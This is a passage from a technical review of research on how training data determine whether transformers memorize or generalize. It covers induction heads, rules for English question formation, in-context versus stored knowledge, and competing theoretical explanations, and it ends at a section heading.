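$$\frac{\text{positional link}}{\text{trigger link}} \approx \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\frac{1}{N_{\text{trg}}}\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell} = N_{\text{trg}}\,R.$$

The trigger link is stronger when $R$ is below about $1/N_{\text{trg}}$, which explains how the bounds in the theorem scale. With two triggers and a fixed filler length of 3, the positional link is twice as strong as the trigger link. With lengths from 3 to 8, the quotient is 0.55, so the trigger link is almost twice as strong. Kawata and colleagues trained networks on both datasets and plotted the weights. The link from position 9 to position 5 dominated with the fixed length, and the trigger links dominated with the varied lengths.

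In the proof, the best position's score is at least twice any other's. The large gradient step then magnifies the difference, so the softmax gives this position almost all the attention.

Both networks contain both kinds of link, so someone who found trigger links in the first network's weights could easily conclude that it copies with an induction head, even though the shortcut determines its output. The calculation also covers only the first steps of training, so the theorem cannot rule out a later reversal like the one in the image experiments, where one strategy led early and another took over.

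### Checking the theorem in trained networks

Kawata and colleagues trained one-layer networks on 8,192 sequences each. They tried many combinations of shortest and longest filler length between 3 and 15. Accuracy on sequences with unequal stretches tended to rise as the longest length increased. With more triggers, networks needed a wider range of lengths to generalize.

The errors also fit the explanation. Networks trained on a narrow range often output the token in the middle of the sequence. Others output the token at the position that would have been correct in the shortest training sequences, regardless of where the second trigger was. The shortest sequences produce the strongest positional signal, and this second kind of error should be especially likely when there are few triggers.

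Kawata and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on a three-layer transformer with MLPs, trained in the standard way and without the previous token in its input. With one trigger and lengths up to 40, a wider range again improved accuracy on unequal stretches and reduced both kinds of error, though the change was less sharp than in the simplified network. This is useful support because the network had to learn the whole induction head. But they stopped training once accuracy on sequences like those in training passed 90%, so longer training might shift the boundary. Their test sequences also had the same total lengths as the training sequences, so the experiment did not test the theorem's claim that copying is correct at other lengths too.

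### The cost of variety

More triggers make the general rule harder to learn, although more tasks made it easier in the regression and Markov chain experiments. The network has to learn a separate trigger link for each trigger, while the same positional shortcut works for all of them. The effect of more varied data therefore depends on which of the competing rules requires the network to learn more as variety increases.

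Adding more filler lengths can lower the ratio very slowly, because the shortest lengths dominate the sum. Suppose there are ten triggers and the threshold is 1/10. Reaching the threshold takes more than 12,000 equally likely lengths if they start from $\ell = 1$, but only 17 if they start from $\ell = 10$.

Longer sequences take more compute, however, since attention's compute grows with the square of the length. Kawata and colleagues show that the way to reach a ratio of $1/N_{\text{trg}}$ with the least compute is to use lengths from 1 to $N_{\text{trg}}$, with probabilities proportional to length. For four triggers, lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 would make up 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the data. This calculation ignores the unknown constants in the theorem and uses shorter lengths than the proof allows, so it is a guideline at best.

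Other properties of the data affect whether copying emerges. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a softmax attention layer jumped from averaging over all positions to copying when the training set reached about 300 examples, with no partial solution in between. The experiments include only runs that reached the best available solution, so they show when copying becomes the best solution but not how often training finds it. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) studied natural and synthetic text and found that a boundary for the formation of induction heads depends on how often pairs of neighboring tokens repeat and how reliable those repetitions are.

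### Two rules for English grammar

English speakers turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question by moving "does" to the front, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" They are following a *hierarchical rule*, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. A *linear rule*, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, would give "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" In many sentences, the first auxiliary is also the main clause's auxiliary, so both rules give the same question.

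*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) describes a training set in which every question fits both rules. The main auxiliary's position varies between sentences, so a network cannot find it by counting words. This rules out the kind of positional shortcut that the copying task allowed, but not the linear rule.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) uses this task and a similar one in which the network changes a sentence from past to present tense. In the tense task, the linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, and the hierarchical rule makes it agree with the subject.

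| Input | Used in | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | training | Does ... | Does ... |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | test | Doesn't ... | Does ... |
| My zebra behind the peacock smiled. | training | smiles | smiles |
| My zebra behind the peacocks smiled. | test | smile | smiles |

On the out-of-distribution test, a network that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%. For questions, random guessing scores about 25%.

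### Evidence from a different task

Qin and colleagues suspected that the choice of rule depends on *center-embedded* sentences, in which one clause interrupts another. In "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", for example, a clause separates "keys" from "are". To predict the verb in such sentences, a network must keep track of the subject across a clause of varying length. In a *right-branching* sentence, the extra clause comes at the end and the subject stays close to its verb, so knowing which word usually follows which is often enough to predict the verb.

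Center-embedded sentences could not appear among the training questions, because the two rules give different answers for them. The dataset instead includes them in a second task, in which the network repeats a sentence unchanged. Repeating a sentence involves no choice of auxiliary, so these examples don't reveal the correct rule for questions.

The researchers trained six-layer transformers from scratch for 300,000 steps, using the same 50 seeds for each version of the training data. All the versions contained the same questions and differed only in the copied sentences. Every network formed questions perfectly on sentences like those in training. On the out-of-distribution test, the results were very different:

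- With no copied sentences, or only right-branching ones, all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule.
- With only center-embedded copied sentences, most seeds learned it.

Networks that failed to learn the hierarchical rule did not always learn the linear one. With no center-embedded sentences, accuracy was close to 25%, as if the networks were guessing. When 1% of the copied sentences were center-embedded and 99% were right-branching, accuracy was consistently 0%, so those networks did follow the linear rule. When all the copied sentences were center-embedded, replacing just 1% of them with right-branching ones made networks much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. A description of the regime therefore has to include even very small parts of the training set.

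The tense task gave a similar result without any copying, because center-embedded sentences in that task can fit both rules. When 5% of the training sentences were center-embedded, the model scored below chance on right-branching test sentences for most random seeds. When the share rose to 50%, the model followed the hierarchical rule on both types of sentence for a majority of seeds.

The earlier paper *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) explained hierarchical learning differently. According to Qin and colleagues, it found that transformers learned the hierarchical rule only if they trained as language models, predicting every word in the sequence. The two explanations may well be compatible. A network that predicts every word must predict the verb in the middle of a center-embedded sentence, and the subject helps it do so. A network trained only on its output could repeat the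 sentence word by word without connecting the subject to its verb. On this reading, the data contain evidence about sentence structure, and the training objective determines whether that evidence is useful to the network.

### Seeds that settle and seeds that do not

Not every network settled on a rule. In some runs, accuracy on the out-of-distribution test swung up and down throughout training. Qin and colleagues saved each network every 2,000 steps and measured these swings by their *total variation*, the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

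$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}\right|.$$

In a run of 300,000 steps, $n$ is about 150. A network that climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of about 0.007, however fast it climbs. One that alternates between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint has a total variation of 0.6.

The researchers then mixed center-embedded and right-branching copied sentences in five different proportions and trained 50 seeds on each mixture. Every stable run ended at about 100% or about 0%. When one type of sentence dominated, most seeds settled on the same rule. In more mixed data, such as 10% right-branching sentences, some stable runs ended at 0% and others at 100%, and more seeds were unstable.

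Qin and colleagues saw this bimodal result clearly only after they excluded the unstable runs. Some link between stability and extreme scores is unavoidable, because a network that always follows one rule will have a stable score. But a network could also have settled at a steady 60%, and in these mixtures none did, which supports the view that the two rules are real alternatives. It does not mean that every seed leads to one of them, and the final score of an unstable run depends partly on when training happens to stop.

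Accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences does not show which rule a network follows. It stayed perfect while networks moved between rules, because the training questions contain no example on which the rules disagree. The training loss was also stable and nearly the same for all seeds. With the original dataset, every run scored 0% on the out-of-distribution test when the training loss leveled off. Many runs began to follow the hierarchical rule only later, a delay that resembles grokking. A researcher who stopped training when the loss leveled off would have concluded that transformers learn the linear rule.

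### Too few sentence structures to learn a rule

The mix of sentence types affects which rule a network learns, but whether it learns a general rule at all depends on how varied the sentences are. Qin and colleagues measured this variety by counting distinct syntax trees, which describe how the parts of a sentence fit together. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree, although they have no words in common. The researchers kept 50,000 questions and 50,000 center-embedded copied sentences and changed only the number of trees among the copied sentences:

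| Distinct trees | Accuracy during training | What the networks learned |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | No general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable | Depends on the seed and on when training stops |
| 50 or more | Stable | The hierarchical rule |

In the lowest range, networks memorized sentence structures rather than whole sentences. When all the copied sentences had the same tree, networks applied the hierarchical rule to test sentences with that tree or a similar one, but their accuracy fell to about 25% on very different trees. With five trees, accuracy no longer depended on how similar a test sentence was to the training sentences.

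Stability alone therefore does not show that a network has learned a general rule. A memorizing network can score a steady 40%, say, because it handles some sentence structures and guesses on the rest. Qin and colleagues therefore also counted how many seeds ended above 95% or below 5%. That count was high only when there were many trees.

The same pattern appeared for the linear rule. Right-branching sentences vary little in structure, so the researchers made 1% of the copied sentences center-embedded and varied the number of different trees only in that 1%. Networks memorized structures when there were few trees and settled on the linear rule when there were many. The middle range was again unstable. The variety of trees in about 500 of the 50,000 copied sentences thus determined whether networks learned a rule that most of the other sentences favored. Lack of variety may explain why networks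 trained on right-branching sentences alone learned neither rule.

Qin and colleagues name the three ranges after what the networks do in them, such as the "memorization regime". Defining them by the number of trees is safer. The particular numbers probably depend on the setup, which used a vocabulary of about 70 words and a simple artificial grammar.

### Natural text

A recent experiment with real sentences found a much smaller effect. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on two versions of Wikipedia text. In one version, half of the sentences gave evidence for the hierarchical rule, either because another noun phrase came between the subject and its verb or because the sentence was deeply embedded. The researchers removed all such sentences from the other version. The networks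 then continued training on text without this evidence.

When both stages were in English, the evidence raised accuracy on artificial test sentences from 56.0% to 61.5%, where guessing would score 50%. On a smaller set of natural sentences, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 69.9%. These gains are in the same direction as Qin and colleagues' results, but the networks did not switch from one rule to the other. The design was poorly suited to producing a large effect, because the first stage used only 50 million tokens and the researchers kept the transformer layers fixed at the start of the second. With German, Russian or Japanese in the first stage, accuracy on the artificial English sentences rose by less than two percentage points.

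When Yamaguchi and colleagues also gave the same English words different token numbers in the two stages, the benefit of the earlier evidence did not carry over. If the networks had learned an abstract rule about sentence structure, at least some of the benefit should have remained. From the evidence in natural text, they seem to have learned something more closely tied to particular words.

### A rule without a circuit

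Qin and colleagues inferred the rules from the networks' answers and did not trace a circuit for either rule. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) looks inside 79 networks trained on the question task with essentially only the seed differing. (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also uses this task.) The networks again formed a linear and a hierarchical group.

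Li and colleagues found that 59 of the 79 networks had at least one attention head that attends to the main auxiliary just before the network produces the question. They identified these heads using only sentences on which the two rules agree, but the presence of such a head predicts fairly well how a network will treat unfamiliar sentences. Their reported figures imply that about 45 of the 59 networks with such a head favored the hierarchical rule on the out-of-distribution test, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one.

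This head may not be what carries out the hierarchical rule. When the researchers ablated these heads, average out-of-distribution accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on familiar sentences did not change. Other parts of the network may carry out the rule, or may take over when the heads are missing. So far, the hierarchical rule describes what these networks output, and networks that follow it may compute it in different ways.

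A second task in the same paper shows that it can be risky to infer a network's rule from its answers on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers to recognize balanced parentheses. On the training strings, checking for proper nesting gave the same answers as checking only for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The two rules give different answers on "())(", which has equal numbers but is wrongly nested. On such strings, some networks followed the nesting rule and others followed the counting rule. A third group of one-layer networks answered according to the first symbol.

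The networks in the third group were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so they could not have been using the first symbol there, because that method would have failed on half of the unbalanced ones. They used one rule on familiar inputs and another on unfamiliar ones. An out-of-distribution test shows what a network does on the test inputs, but showing that it does the same thing on its training data takes further evidence.

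## Evidence from language models

The toy experiments depend on knowing how many tasks the training data contain. Nobody can count the tasks in a collection of web pages, because it is unclear where one task ends and the next begins, so researchers have no ideal predictors to compare a language model with. Instead, they study whether a model answers from its prompt or from facts stored in its weights, and how the training data affect which it uses. With controlled data, the effects are large, and models trained on natural text go through similar shifts. But no one has shown a task-diversity threshold in natural text comparable to those for regression and Markov chains.

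### A gate that compares errors

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* describes the choice with a simple mathematical model. An in-weights predictor $g$ looks only at the query $x$ and keeps a separate stored answer for each one. An in-context predictor $h$ averages the labels in the context and gives more weight to examples that resemble the query, much as an induction head does. A gate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, mixes them:

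$$f(\tilde{x}) = \alpha(\tilde{x})\,g(x) + \left(1-\alpha(\tilde{x})\right)h(\tilde{x}),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the query together with its context. The gate can take a different value for every input, and the ideal gate picks whichever predictor has the lower expected error on new data. Training can approximate this choice because each new example tests both predictors before they learn from it.

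The in-weights predictor improves every time it sees the same query. With $C$ possible labels and $N_x$ exposures, its loss can come within about

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log N_x}{N_x}$$

of the lowest possible value. The in-context predictor has a minimum loss that it cannot get below if some labels in the context are irrelevant, because it always gives them a little weight. With the settings that the paper uses to plot these bounds (ten labels and eight context examples), that minimum is about 0.13 when four of the examples are irrelevant. The bound for the in-weights predictor is roughly 0.22 after 100 exposures and 0.04 after 1,000.

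In-context learning should therefore appear when the data contain many items that are individually rare but predictable from the context. It should fade once each item has appeared often enough in training, but last if something keeps the model from memorizing the items accurately. Small transformers trained on artificial data behaved this way. With moderate noise in the inputs, in-context learning faded as the dataset grew, but it lasted with twice as much noise.

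Wrong labels can favor either copying from the context or memory. Suppose there are two possible labels and 10% of examples are mislabeled. If the context label and the target label are always wrong together, copying is always right and memory fails 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, copying fails whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which is 18% of the time, so memory is better.

The theory makes no clear prediction when both predictors can be perfect. In that case, in-context learning lasted in one experiment and partly faded in another, which used Omniglot. The theory also assumes two separate predictors, whereas Singh and colleagues found strategies that share a layer. It is best read as an account of which method prevails, since it does not explain how either circuit forms.

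### Eight new facts in a language model

The same researchers tested the idea on Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They finetuned it on eight questions about where someone lives, four with real names and cities and four with invented ones. Afterward, the model gave the right city for all four real names and two of the invented ones.

They then began each question with a false statement that placed the person in Kjheergg, the invented city from the earlier example. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. The finetuned model did so four times and gave the city from its finetuning twice. Its other two answers, "Kxxh" and "Kjee", match neither city and may be faulty copies of the name in the prompt.

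The finetuning caused the change, but the researchers asked only eight questions and did not vary the number of facts or the size of the model. Without a false statement in the prompt, the finetuned model was almost certain that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston and Benjamin in Buenos Aires. With a false statement, it put 89% on Kingston for Kaitlyn but 96% on Kjheergg for Benjamin. The answer evidently depends on more than the model's confidence in the stored fact. The city in the prompt also matters, since the model almost always followed the prompt when the false city was Toronto.

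### Repetition, errors and rare facts

In a controlled study of pretraining, *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on invented biographies of 50,000 people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university and major. They tested whether the networks could recall these facts and find facts about unfamiliar people in the context, and which source the networks followed when the context contradicted their training.

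Networks trained on documents that stated each fact once learned only to recall facts. Other networks were trained on documents with two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. These networks had to recall a fact at its first mention but could copy it from the context at the second. They learned both skills, starting with copying. When the context contradicted a fact from training, they consistently followed the context, even for facts they had learned well.

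Next, the researchers replaced a small share of the values in the earlier paragraph, so that it sometimes disagreed with the later one. With only 1% of values changed, networks still relied on the context early in training but shifted to stored facts as their recall improved. This fits the gate model, because copying fails about 1% of the time and recall can become more accurate than that. The wrong labels that Bratulić and colleagues used had the opposite effect because copying them never failed.

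The networks that moved to stored facts also became worse at using the context for unfamiliar people, about whom they had nothing stored. Kim and colleagues could prevent most of this loss by making some people much more common in the training data than others, with a Zipf exponent of 1. The table shows accuracy on unfamiliar people at the end of training:

| Values changed | All people equally common | Some people much more common |
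|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

Networks trained on the skewed data came to prefer stored facts for the most common 5% of people but continued to prefer the context for the rarest 5%. Copying from the context remained useful throughout training because of the rare people. When the distribution was skewed but no values were changed, networks still relied too much on the context.

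If the gate model is right, there may be no fixed threshold between 0 and 1% of changed values. Any amount of disagreement would eventually favor stored facts, provided recall can become more accurate than copying, and smaller amounts would just take longer to do so.

### Longer contexts and weaker recall

An experiment on real books supports the same conclusion. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained language models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from Project Gutenberg, using only books long enough to fill the largest context windows. At each size, they changed only the context window, which is the amount of text a model can use at once. At all four sizes, accuracy on questions answered without supporting text peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and declined at longer windows.

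They propose that a model has less need to store information that its context already supplies. They also prove that a longer context never increases the minimum amount of information the weights must hold to reach a given loss. However, the proof shows only that a model could store less, and training might not produce such a model.

The decline could also have happened simply because the test questions were much shorter than the longest training windows. Uzunoglu and colleagues found signs that the best window depends on the length of the test inputs. Their finetuning experiments on Qwen3 models are better evidence for their explanation, because the experiments kept the number of documents fixed and varied how many were relevant. Increasing the number of relevant documents made the models less accurate when they later had none.

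### Unfamiliar words during pretraining

Other researchers study checkpoints of models that somebody else has trained. They can see what changes during training on natural text, but they cannot change the data, so they cannot tell which property of the text causes those changes.

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied whether models can use the context when a word carries no information. Readers can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug" even if they have never seen the word before. The researchers replaced the noun and the adjective in such sentences with random vectors, then used a probe trained on ordinary sentences to read each word's part of speech from the seventh layer of BERT, an early language model.

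Across three seeds, accuracy on the random vectors rose early in training and fell to chance by the end. Pythia-1.4B, one of a family of open models with many public checkpoints, showed a similar decline. On sentences like "The happy is dog", BERT relied less and less on a word's position and more on its usual part of speech.

The models' use of context with familiar words declined much more slowly, so they had not lost in-context learning in general. Later layers may have adapted to the embeddings of real words (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), which would make random vectors increasingly unfamiliar inputs.

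Anand and colleagues tested a remedy in small networks trained on an artificial part-of-speech task. Every 1,000 steps, they reset all the embeddings to random values, so later layers could not depend on anything stored there. The networks then kept their ability to handle new words for every word distribution they tried, but could no longer store information in their embeddings. When the researchers stopped the resets at a suitable point partway through training, the networks used stored information for common words and the context for rare or new ones. L2 regularization, which had preserved in-context learning in the image experiments, did not preserve the ability to handle new words.

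*Facts in Stats* (2025) also suggests that the embeddings affect whether a model learns a general solution. In its controlled experiments, training data with little variety impaired both factual recall and the learning of statistical patterns. When the researchers inserted input or output embeddings from a network trained on varied data, the rest of the model could learn a general solution from the same low-variety data.

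Anand and colleagues tried a milder intervention on a pretrained model, GPT-2 large. They finetuned it for 2,000 steps, replacing about 10% of the tokens at each step with random vectors. This greatly improved its accuracy on logic problems with unfamiliar tokens, while ordinary finetuning on the same text did not. It is an open question whether resets would work in large-scale pretraining.

### From induction heads to task representations

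The heads that support in-context learning can also change roles during pretraining. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with *function vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task. For example, if a prompt gives pairs of opposites, these heads carry something like the instruction to produce an opposite. Function vector heads resemble the task recognition head in the Markov chain networks.

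To find such heads, the researchers shuffled the answers among a prompt's examples, which makes the task unrecognizable. They then replaced one head's output with its average on unshuffled prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. Accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt rose throughout, so the mechanism changed without the loss of ability seen in the image experiments.

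The researchers also ablated heads in twelve fully trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function vector heads clearly lowered accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also among the top function vector heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

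This result seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that function vector heads develop from induction heads. Alternatively, the heads that seem to change may perform several functions at once, which would lower their induction scores. The ablations support the first explanation, because heads with high function vector scores and low induction scores were important. But some function vector heads did not look like induction heads at any checkpoint.

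The order of events can't settle this, because in-context learning also came first in the image networks, yet preventing it did not stop the hybrid strategy from forming. Yin and Steinhardt propose a similar test for language models, by removing induction heads during training.

### Shifts in preference before and after finetuning

In public checkpoints of Pythia models of several sizes, Kim and colleagues found that the preference for context over stored facts first grew and then declined during training, as it had in their networks trained on inconsistent biographies. The match is encouraging, but natural text differs from the biographies in many ways, any of which could have produced the same rise and fall.

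When a fact in the context conflicted with one stored in the model, Pythia-6.9B gave the stored fact 87% of the time and the fact in the context 5% of the time by the end of pretraining. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the figures were 18% and 78%.

Comparing a model only before and after training can miss changes in between. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) measured models repeatedly during instruction tuning. The share of conflicts in which Llama 2 7B followed the context rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. They found the same rise and fall in Pythia and Mistral models and with three instruction datasets.

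They attribute the decline to examples in which the context repeats something the model already knows. Early in finetuning, examples with new information in the context have a higher loss, so they affect the weights more. Once the model has learned those, it can still lower its loss on the redundant examples by relying more on stored facts. Removing all examples without a context did not prevent the decline, which fits this explanation because the redundant examples remained.

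### Thresholds for circuits and facts

Some sharp boundaries also appear in data closer to natural text, but they separate other outcomes, such as whether induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues located this boundary by training 60 two-layer networks on text generated from the word-pair statistics of real web pages. When 10% of positions held a token that had already appeared in the context, induction heads formed if the same continuation followed 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time. On unmodified web text, no induction heads formed with context windows of 16 tokens or fewer.

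This is a data threshold for forming a circuit. The experiment does not show whether crossing it switches a network between memorizing and generalizing, because it does not identify what the networks without induction heads do instead.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports on models trained on a mix of fact-dense text, such as biographies, and other text. The models stored few of the facts until the share of fact-dense text passed a critical value, and then stored many more. Below that value, longer training barely helped. Larger models needed a smaller share, and the transition also appeared in Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The experiment did not test whether models below the critical value made more use of the context.

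The effect of repeating text also has no single threshold. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens and varied how many times each appeared. An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage, and that number tended to be lower for larger models. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), repeated mathematical text was nearly as useful as new text, while Wikipedia text became much less useful after more than two repetitions. Both papers measure only the loss, so their results don't show whether repetition changed how the models use context.

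## Why data switch the algorithm: rival explanations

The memorizing predictor always has the lowest training loss, so an explanation of the switch must account for why training ever produces the generalizing predictor and why many networks later stop using it. Some researchers point to the simplicity of the generalizing solution, others to how quickly its circuit forms or to the shape of the loss around it. These explanations often predict similar curves, so the most useful evidence comes from the few experiments where their predictions differ.

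### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a choice between two hypotheses, the memorizing predictor $M$ and the generalizing predictor $G$. Their formula follows in four steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of $M$ over $G$ are the sum of two terms. One compares how probable each predictor makes the training data, and the other compares how plausible each was beforehand.
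2. Let $L_M$ and $L_G$ be the predictors' average losses per training sequence. After $n$ sequences, the data term is $n\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L = L_G - L_M$. It favors memorizing and grows with $n$.
3. A network learns less from each sequence than an ideal Bayesian would. Its excess loss typically shrinks as a power of training time, in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$ after $N$ steps. Adding up that excess over training gives an effective number of sequences, $n = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant.
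4. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first. If $K_Q$ is the length of the shortest program that implements predictor $Q$, its prior probability is proportional to $2^{-K_Q^{\beta}}$. The exponent $\beta$ allows for the difference between a short program and one that a transformer finds easy to implement.

Together, these steps give the log-odds

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D), \qquad \Delta K = \ln 2\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right),$$

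where $D$ is the number of training tasks. The loss term grows during training and the complexity penalty does not. The network's predictions are then a blend, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on $M$ and the rest on $G$.

The third step is the loosest. It defines $\gamma$ by dividing by a predictor's own loss, then uses the same $\gamma$ for both predictors.

The switch from generalizing to memorizing occurs when $\eta = 0$, which gives the time of transience:

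$$N^{*}(D) = \left(\frac{\Delta K(D)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is 10 and the loss gap is 0.05. The switch comes at $(10/0.05)^2 = 40{,}000$ steps. The weight on memorizing rises from about 1% at 10,000 steps to about 99% at 90,000. Halving the loss gap to 0.025 moves the switch to $(10/0.025)^2 = 160{,}000$ steps, four times as late.

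Adding tasks usually narrows the loss gap and raises the penalty, because there is more to store. The time of transience, $N^*$, therefore grows faster than the number of tasks. On this account, a task-diversity threshold is the number of tasks above which $N^*$ exceeds the length of the experiment, so the threshold would be higher in a longer run.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urns, linear regression and a classification task. For each setup, they trained 11 networks on 4 to 4,096 tasks. They fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using 80% of the combinations of training time and task number, and tested the formula on the rest. They repeated this for 72 setups with different context lengths, dimensions and MLP widths.

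| Task | Measure of fit to the networks' predictions | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | $R^2$ | 0.97 |
| Classification | Agreement | 0.92 |
| Urns | Rank correlation | 0.97 |

These figures alone could overstate the formula's accuracy. The comparison uses sequences from training tasks, where the two predictors often nearly agree, so even poorly chosen weights might predict the outputs well. A stricter test compares the formula's weight on $M$ with the network's relative distance from the two predictors, which the researchers had not used in fitting. The correlations were 0.98 or higher in all three tasks. Leaving out any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without $\alpha$, for example, the formula predicted that networks would memorize much too early.

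The formula does not apply at the very start of training, when a network resembles neither predictor. The researchers excluded that period with a cutoff they chose by hand.

The weakest part is the measure of complexity. The length of the shortest program can't be computed, so the researchers estimated it by compression. They wrote each predictor as Python code, removed the comments, added any stored data the predictor needs, compressed the result with four standard programs and used the size of the smallest file as the estimate. The memorizing predictor's file includes the table of training tasks, so it grows with $D$, while the generalizing predictor's file stays the same size.

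A short Python program may still be hard for a transformer to learn. In three classification setups, networks trained on few items memorized them, although the memorizing and generalizing predictors had compressed files of about the same size and similar losses. The formula fit these cases only after the researchers multiplied the generalizing predictor's code size by five. This after-the-fact correction suggests that copying from the context is harder for a transformer than the length of the code implies.

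The formula also predicts that networks keep moving toward the memorizing predictor even when they train on many tasks. Raventós and colleagues had claimed the opposite for regression above the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found that, with 256 and 512 regression tasks, networks moved closer to both dMMSE and ridge regression over 100,000 steps but approached dMMSE faster. Measuring only the distance from ridge regression would miss this drift.

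This is good evidence that a network can approach ridge regression and still memorize later. It is weaker evidence against a threshold number of tasks, because 512 is well below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in a small model with vectors of the same length, so they too would expect such a network to memorize eventually.

The drift also did not always continue as predicted. With a constant learning rate, some networks leveled off before they had fully memorized. Gradually lowering the rate brought them closer to the formula, but in regression this effect largely disappeared when the initial warm-up, during which the learning rate rises, lasted 5,000 steps instead of 500. In an urn experiment with up to 10 million steps, the networks with the most tasks also switched later than the formula predicted.

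### A race between circuits

Nguyen and Reddy explain the switch without appealing to a preference for simplicity. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, they trained a network with one attention layer and a three-layer MLP on a fixed set of $D$ items, each a random vector with one of two labels. The network saw 100 labeled items, then one of them again without its label. It could copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights. Networks memorized when $D$ was far below 10,000 and learned to copy when it was far above.

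The theory assumes that the MLP memorizes, the attention layer copies, and the network adds their outputs. The two circuits interact only because they reduce the same loss. Let $c(t)$ be the average probability that the MLP, on its own, still gives to the wrong label at time $t$. It starts at one half and falls as the MLP memorizes. The attention circuit learns at a rate proportional to $c(t)$, so it slows down as the MLP leaves fewer errors to correct. The total learning time available to it is

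$$I_D = 2\int_0^\infty c(t)\,dt.$$

The network learns to copy if the attention circuit needs less time than $I_D$, the time the MLP needs to finish memorizing. If the MLP lacks the capacity to finish, $I_D$ is infinite and copying always appears eventually. But when Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs alone on 500 to 50,000 items, $I_D$ was finite every time, so these MLPs had enough capacity and the outcome depended on whether the attention circuit or the MLP learned faster.

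The same measurements produced a *memorization scaling law*, $I_D \propto D^{0.7}$. Doubling the number of items multiplies the available time by about 1.6. The time needed to learn copying is proportional to the context length $\ell$, because at first the matching item gets only about $1/\ell$ of the attention. Setting the two times equal gives the threshold:

$$D^{*} \propto \ell^{\,1/0.7} \approx \ell^{\,1.43}.$$

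Doubling the context length should therefore raise the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. The exponent measured in the full network was 1.41, which also gives a factor of about 2.7. This agreement is strong support because the prediction came from MLPs trained separately, without an attention layer.

The theory also explains why networks generalize at such different times across seeds. The time depends exponentially on the initial strength of matching in the attention layer, so small initial differences lead to large differences in timing. With about 100 seeds at each context length, the distribution of times had a long tail of late learners. When the number of items is close to the threshold, a network that would have learned late may not learn to copy at all, because by then the MLP has removed most of the loss. At 9,666 items, most of the roughly 250 seeds either learned to copy early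 or had not learned by the end of training.

Nguyen and Reddy explain why copying is transient by adding a penalty on large weights to their model. Once copying works, the MLP continues to memorize very slowly. If the penalty is heavier on the attention layer, the copying circuit shrinks as the MLP makes it less necessary. Without the penalty, copying lasts in their model because copying and memorizing can both label every training item correctly, so memorizing has no lasting advantage in loss.

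The assumption of separate circuits does not always hold. In Singh and colleagues' image experiments, the competing strategies shared a layer and helped each other form. Nguyen and Reddy do not rule out that capacity sets the threshold in other settings.

### The geometry of the loss

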